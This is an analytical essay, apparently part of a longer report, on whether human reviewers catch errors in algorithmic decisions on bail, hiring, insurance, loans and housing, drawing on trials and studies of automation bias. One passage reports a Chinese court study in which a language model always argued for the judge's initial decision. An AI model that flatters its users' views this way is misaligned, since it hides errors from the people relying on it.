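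Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the randomised trial in Dane County. The judge's decision matched the risk score's recommendation 69.9% of the time when the judge hadn't seen the recommendation and 75.5% when the judge had. Seeing it didn't make the decisions more accurate, but with or without it, the judge did better than the score would have done alone.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the trial's final report, also found that the score changed decisions but not what happened afterwards. Among defendants who scored five out of six for risk of new crime, officials released 58% without cash bail when they couldn't see the score and 45% when they could. Across all cases, new criminal activity followed in 27% of those where officials didn't have the score and 28% of those where they did,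 a difference that could easily be chance. Time in jail and racial disparities didn't change either.

Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The score was poor at separating risky defendants from safe ones, and only about 5% of defendants seemed to behave differently because of the bail decision. If the second reason is right, even a perfect score and a perfect judge could have changed little, so the trial can't show how much review matters where the decision has a larger effect.

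Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that had developed an algorithm to recommend whether to release or detain defendants, and had tested it locally. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of 37,855 cases, and in 54% of the cases where it recommended detention. Judges who detain more people usually see fewer missed court dates and new arrests among those they release, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. The judges' overrides increased the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

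The city would therefore have done better on average by following its algorithm, whereas Dane County would have done worse. This fits the table, since the city's tool seems to have been the stronger one, but the two studies also used different methods and measures of accuracy.

### When people follow biased advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the evidence to a 1999 study of flight tasks by Linda Skitka and colleagues. In that study, people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when they had automation.

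*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would correct a racially biased hiring tool. The 528 participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian. These four were about equally qualified, while the fifth was unqualified for the job. Participants who passed over the fifth therefore had to pick two people from one group and one from the other.

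The researchers wrote the AI's recommendations themselves. Some favoured neither group, some had a moderate bias based on how real language models had ranked CVs, and some always favoured one group. For well-paid jobs, the results were:

| AI recommendations | Chance of picking more white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Favour neither group | 49% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% |
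| Always favour white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% |
| Always favour the other group | 9% |

People who showed no overall racial preference when working alone reproduced almost all of the AI's bias after seeing its recommendations. Even those who thought the recommendations were poor changed their choices in some conditions. The researchers' Brookings article, *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, concludes that rules requiring a human in the loop don't deal with this problem.

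However, the experiment made it unusually easy to follow the AI. The four candidates were equally good, so it was reasonable to use the AI's advice to break the tie. Each participant also saw only one set of recommendations with extreme bias, which is too few to reveal a pattern. The participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake, though hiring experience made no clear difference to the results. A recruiter might resist more if the AI recommended an obviously worse candidate.

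But real bias often resembles the bias in the experiment, where each recommendation looks defensible and the bias is visible only across many decisions. Suppose software shortlists 50% of one group and 45% of another, equally qualified group. An auditor would need about 1,560 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A recruiter who carefully reads one file at a time could work for months without noticing it.

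There still seems to be no randomised trial of people reviewing the newest language models' outputs in any of the five fields. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes may be harder to catch because they are rarer. If a reviewer checks 1,000 cases in an eight-hour day and the model is wrong in 1% of them, the reviewer sees a mistake about once every 48 minutes and can reasonably expect the next output to be right.

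### Advice that officials use or ignore

Judges seem to follow advice less closely than the participants in the hiring experiment did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that AI tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Any effect may also wear off. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers found in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (2025) that introducing risk scores in a large Texas county reduced pretrial detention by 8.5%, but only for about two months.

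Reviewers' incentives may matter as much as their trust in the algorithm. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they didn't. A recommendation to be lenient made lenient bail 30–40% more common in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges expect less blame for releasing someone who reoffends if the algorithm recommended leniency, so they follow the recommendation even if it contains no new information about the defendant.

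That could be useful if judges jail harmless people out of fear of bad headlines. But the same incentive would discourage a claims reviewer from paying for treatment that the software recommends denying.

### Green's and Elish's objections

Green thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies and found evidence suggesting that people can't do the required oversight well. The policies then legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can adopt one by promising that someone will catch its mistakes.

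For example, voters would probably object if a housing authority let software decide applications and admitted that the software was wrong 20% of the time. With the reviewer from the earlier table, 14% of the decisions would still be wrong, but the authority could say that a human had approved every one. The experiments on AI judges suggest that this would reduce objections, since even brief human review made people see the procedure as fairer.

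Adding a human can also help an organisation avoid rules written for fully automated decisions. Ben Wagner calls this "quasi-automation", according to *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026). Cigna's alleged sign-offs at one claim a second would be an example.

Green would make the institution responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and the public could review the evidence. This is sensible, but it could keep bad human decision-making in place if nobody applies the same test to it. The proposal also fits public agencies better than private lenders and landlords, whose algorithms the public doesn't vote on, so a regulator would have to ask them for the evidence.

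The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), based on several high-profile accidents, that people who work with automated systems, as reviewers do, can end up taking the blame for failures. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, the person blamed protects the technology in a similar way, even if they had little control over what went wrong.

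In the table's second column, the reviewer misses 20 of the AI's mistakes a day, and their name is on each of those decisions. If one of them leads to a lawsuit, the company can point out that the reviewer technically could have changed it, even though the company chose the software and the schedule that allowed 29 seconds per case.

Elish's argument seems to conflict with Albright's finding, since judges appear to use the algorithm to reduce their own blame. The difference may be due to status, because a judge can publicly cite the algorithm's advice and a junior claims reviewer may be unable to. A fair rule would hold reviewers responsible only for mistakes they had the time, information and authority to catch, and hold the organisation responsible for the rest.

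### Giving the reviewer something the AI lacks

Some reviewers do catch a machine's mistakes. Chouldechova et al. (2022) studied a child maltreatment hotline where a technical glitch caused a risk tool to show workers some wrong scores. After the tool was introduced, workers' decisions moved closer to its assessments, but workers still appropriately overrode it in many cases where the score was wrong. This was presumably because they also knew what the caller had said.

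The judges who beat the algorithm in the mid-Atlantic city seem to have had a similar advantage. Angelova and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict each judge's decisions from the data the original tool used. The best 10% of judges did better than their imitations, so they must have added something useful from outside those data. The other judges did worse than their imitations, which suggests that they added mostly noise.

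Both groups had access to the same kinds of extra information. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Extra information therefore helps only if reviewers know which parts matter. A court could teach them this by showing them how their past overrides turned out.

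Parole officers may also have information that a score leaves out. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) found that parolees reoffended less when officers chose stricter supervision than an algorithm recommended. But stricter supervision might reduce reoffending whoever receives it, which weakens the finding as evidence of good judgment.

AI can also give a person better information without recommending a decision. In two hiring experiments described in *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than those chosen from CVs.

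### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who writes down a decision before seeing the AI's can't unconsciously copy it. The hiring experiment indirectly supports this, because participants favoured neither group before they saw any recommendations. But it didn't test whether they would have kept their first choice after seeing the AI's.

Suppose a person and an AI each get 90% of yes-or-no decisions right. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree in 18% of cases, and a second person who is also right 90% of the time could settle those. The final error rate would be 2.8%, made up of 1% where the first person and the AI are both wrong and 1.8% where the second person chooses wrongly. If the first person and the AI rely on the same flawed records and are both wrong in 5% of cases, the final error rate would be 6%. Both rates are lower than the 10% that either would get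 alone, but the method saves no labour because a person still has to decide every case.

Having a person decide first doesn't help if the AI then merely supports that decision. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman cite a study of a Chinese court where judges chose an outcome and then asked a language model to justify it. The model always argued for the judge's initial decision, so the judge could easily overlook errors in that decision. Asking the model for the best argument on the other side would be safer.

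Nielsen and colleagues also recommend showing a judge several AI answers side by side. If the answers conflict, the judge can see that the first one depended partly on chance, which isn't visible in a normal chat window. They worry that judges will turn to AI mainly in hard cases, where it is more likely to fail.

### Sending people fewer cases

A reviewer who sees only the AI's refusals has more time for each. If the AI refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants, the time per case rises from 29 seconds to nearly five minutes. If 30 of those refusals are wrong, a reviewer with the same accuracy as before would correct 15 and wrongly reverse three or four of the 70 correct refusals, leaving about 19 mistakes instead of 30. The extra time should reduce that number further. Review works better on refusals in this example because a larger share of them are wrong.

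Organisations can also send people only the cases the AI marks as uncertain, but this depends on how well the AI detects its likely mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. In an office with 1,000 cases a day, the first system would need 96 more reviews than the second, a difference that comparing accuracy alone would not reveal.

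When an AI is confident but wrong, it doesn't refer the case to a person, which is especially dangerous when the economy changes and old data become misleading. People should therefore also review a random sample of the cases the AI rates as easy. Human underwriters did worse on complex loans in the car-loan experiment, which is another reason not to assume that every difficult case should go to a person.

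### Measuring whether the reviewer is paying attention

An organisation can test reviewers by planting cases with decisions it knows are wrong, with a safeguard to stop those decisions from affecting anyone. If it hides 20 among 1,000 real cases every day and the reviewer catches 60% of them over a month of 20 working days, the margin of error on that rate is about five percentage points.

The result also gives a rough estimate of how many real mistakes the reviewer misses. A reviewer who catches 60% of the planted mistakes and corrects 12 real ones a day is probably missing about eight more. This assumes the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as the real ones, which may not be true, since the people who plant them may not think of the AI's strangest errors.

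In the hiring experiment, participants similarly picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of trials, even though the AI never recommended that person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong, but good evidence that this improves real decisions in the five fields seems to be lacking. It also recommends that overriding the AI should not hurt a reviewer's career. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of cases closed has a strong reason to agree with the software.

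Publishing override rates would help outsiders find organisations where review is only a formality. SmarterArticles describes a dispute over an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore, which dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in roughly a year. Amazon's lawyer wrote that its system generated dismissals without input from supervisors, while the company said supervisors could override it. A count of actual overrides would have been much better evidence of whether supervisors changed the system's decisions.

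But an override rate alone doesn't show whether review is any good. Reviewers who override 0.1% of decisions may be rubber-stamping them or checking an excellent system. The city's judges overrode 18% and mostly made things worse. The rate is more useful alongside the share of planted mistakes that reviewers catch and, where possible, the outcomes of the cases they changed. Publishing the rate alone could encourage managers to set a quota for overrides, which reviewers could easily meet by changing decisions at random.

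### Which check helps most in each field

| Field | Most useful check | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | Audit of the whole system | Review before a foreclosure |
| Insurance | Review before the insurer denies care | Audit of prices and of small claims |
| Jobs | Audit of hiring software | Review before a dismissal |
| Leases | Review before the landlord lets the flat to someone else | Audit of scores and of rent-setting software |
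| Court cases | A human decision before judgment | Appeal to a human in small claims |

For loans, an audit can use repayment data from thousands of borrowers. If the lender also approves a few applicants at random, the audit can estimate how many people the software refuses who would have repaid. A person who rereads the same credit file as the software doesn't have this evidence. Hiring software also needs an audit more than any other check, because small biases show up only across many applicants. But the auditor needs data from several employers to find people whom a shared system rejects everywhere.

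Care denials, evictions, foreclosures and dismissals are different because there are fewer of them and the person affected often knows something that isn't in the file. A patient's doctor can explain why she isn't ready to go home, and a tenant can produce a receipt for the missing payment. Review before the decision gives them time to provide this information if the reviewer contacts them. For rental applications, the most useful review may simply be checking an applicant's eviction record with the court before refusing them.

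Appeals help most when they are easy to request and a late correction still repairs the harm, as with a free hearing over a £50 claim. They are much less help to patients, who rarely appeal, and to renters, who can win an appeal after the flat has been let to someone else.

In court, even careful review of an AI's draft may not be enough, because the draft can pull the judge toward its conclusion. A judge who reaches a provisional decision first and then uses AI to look for mistakes gets a second opinion without starting from the AI's answer.

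An audit doesn't help people the system has already wronged unless someone reopens their cases. A regulator that finds a fault should be able to order those cases reopened, so that people don't each have to discover the same mistake and appeal.
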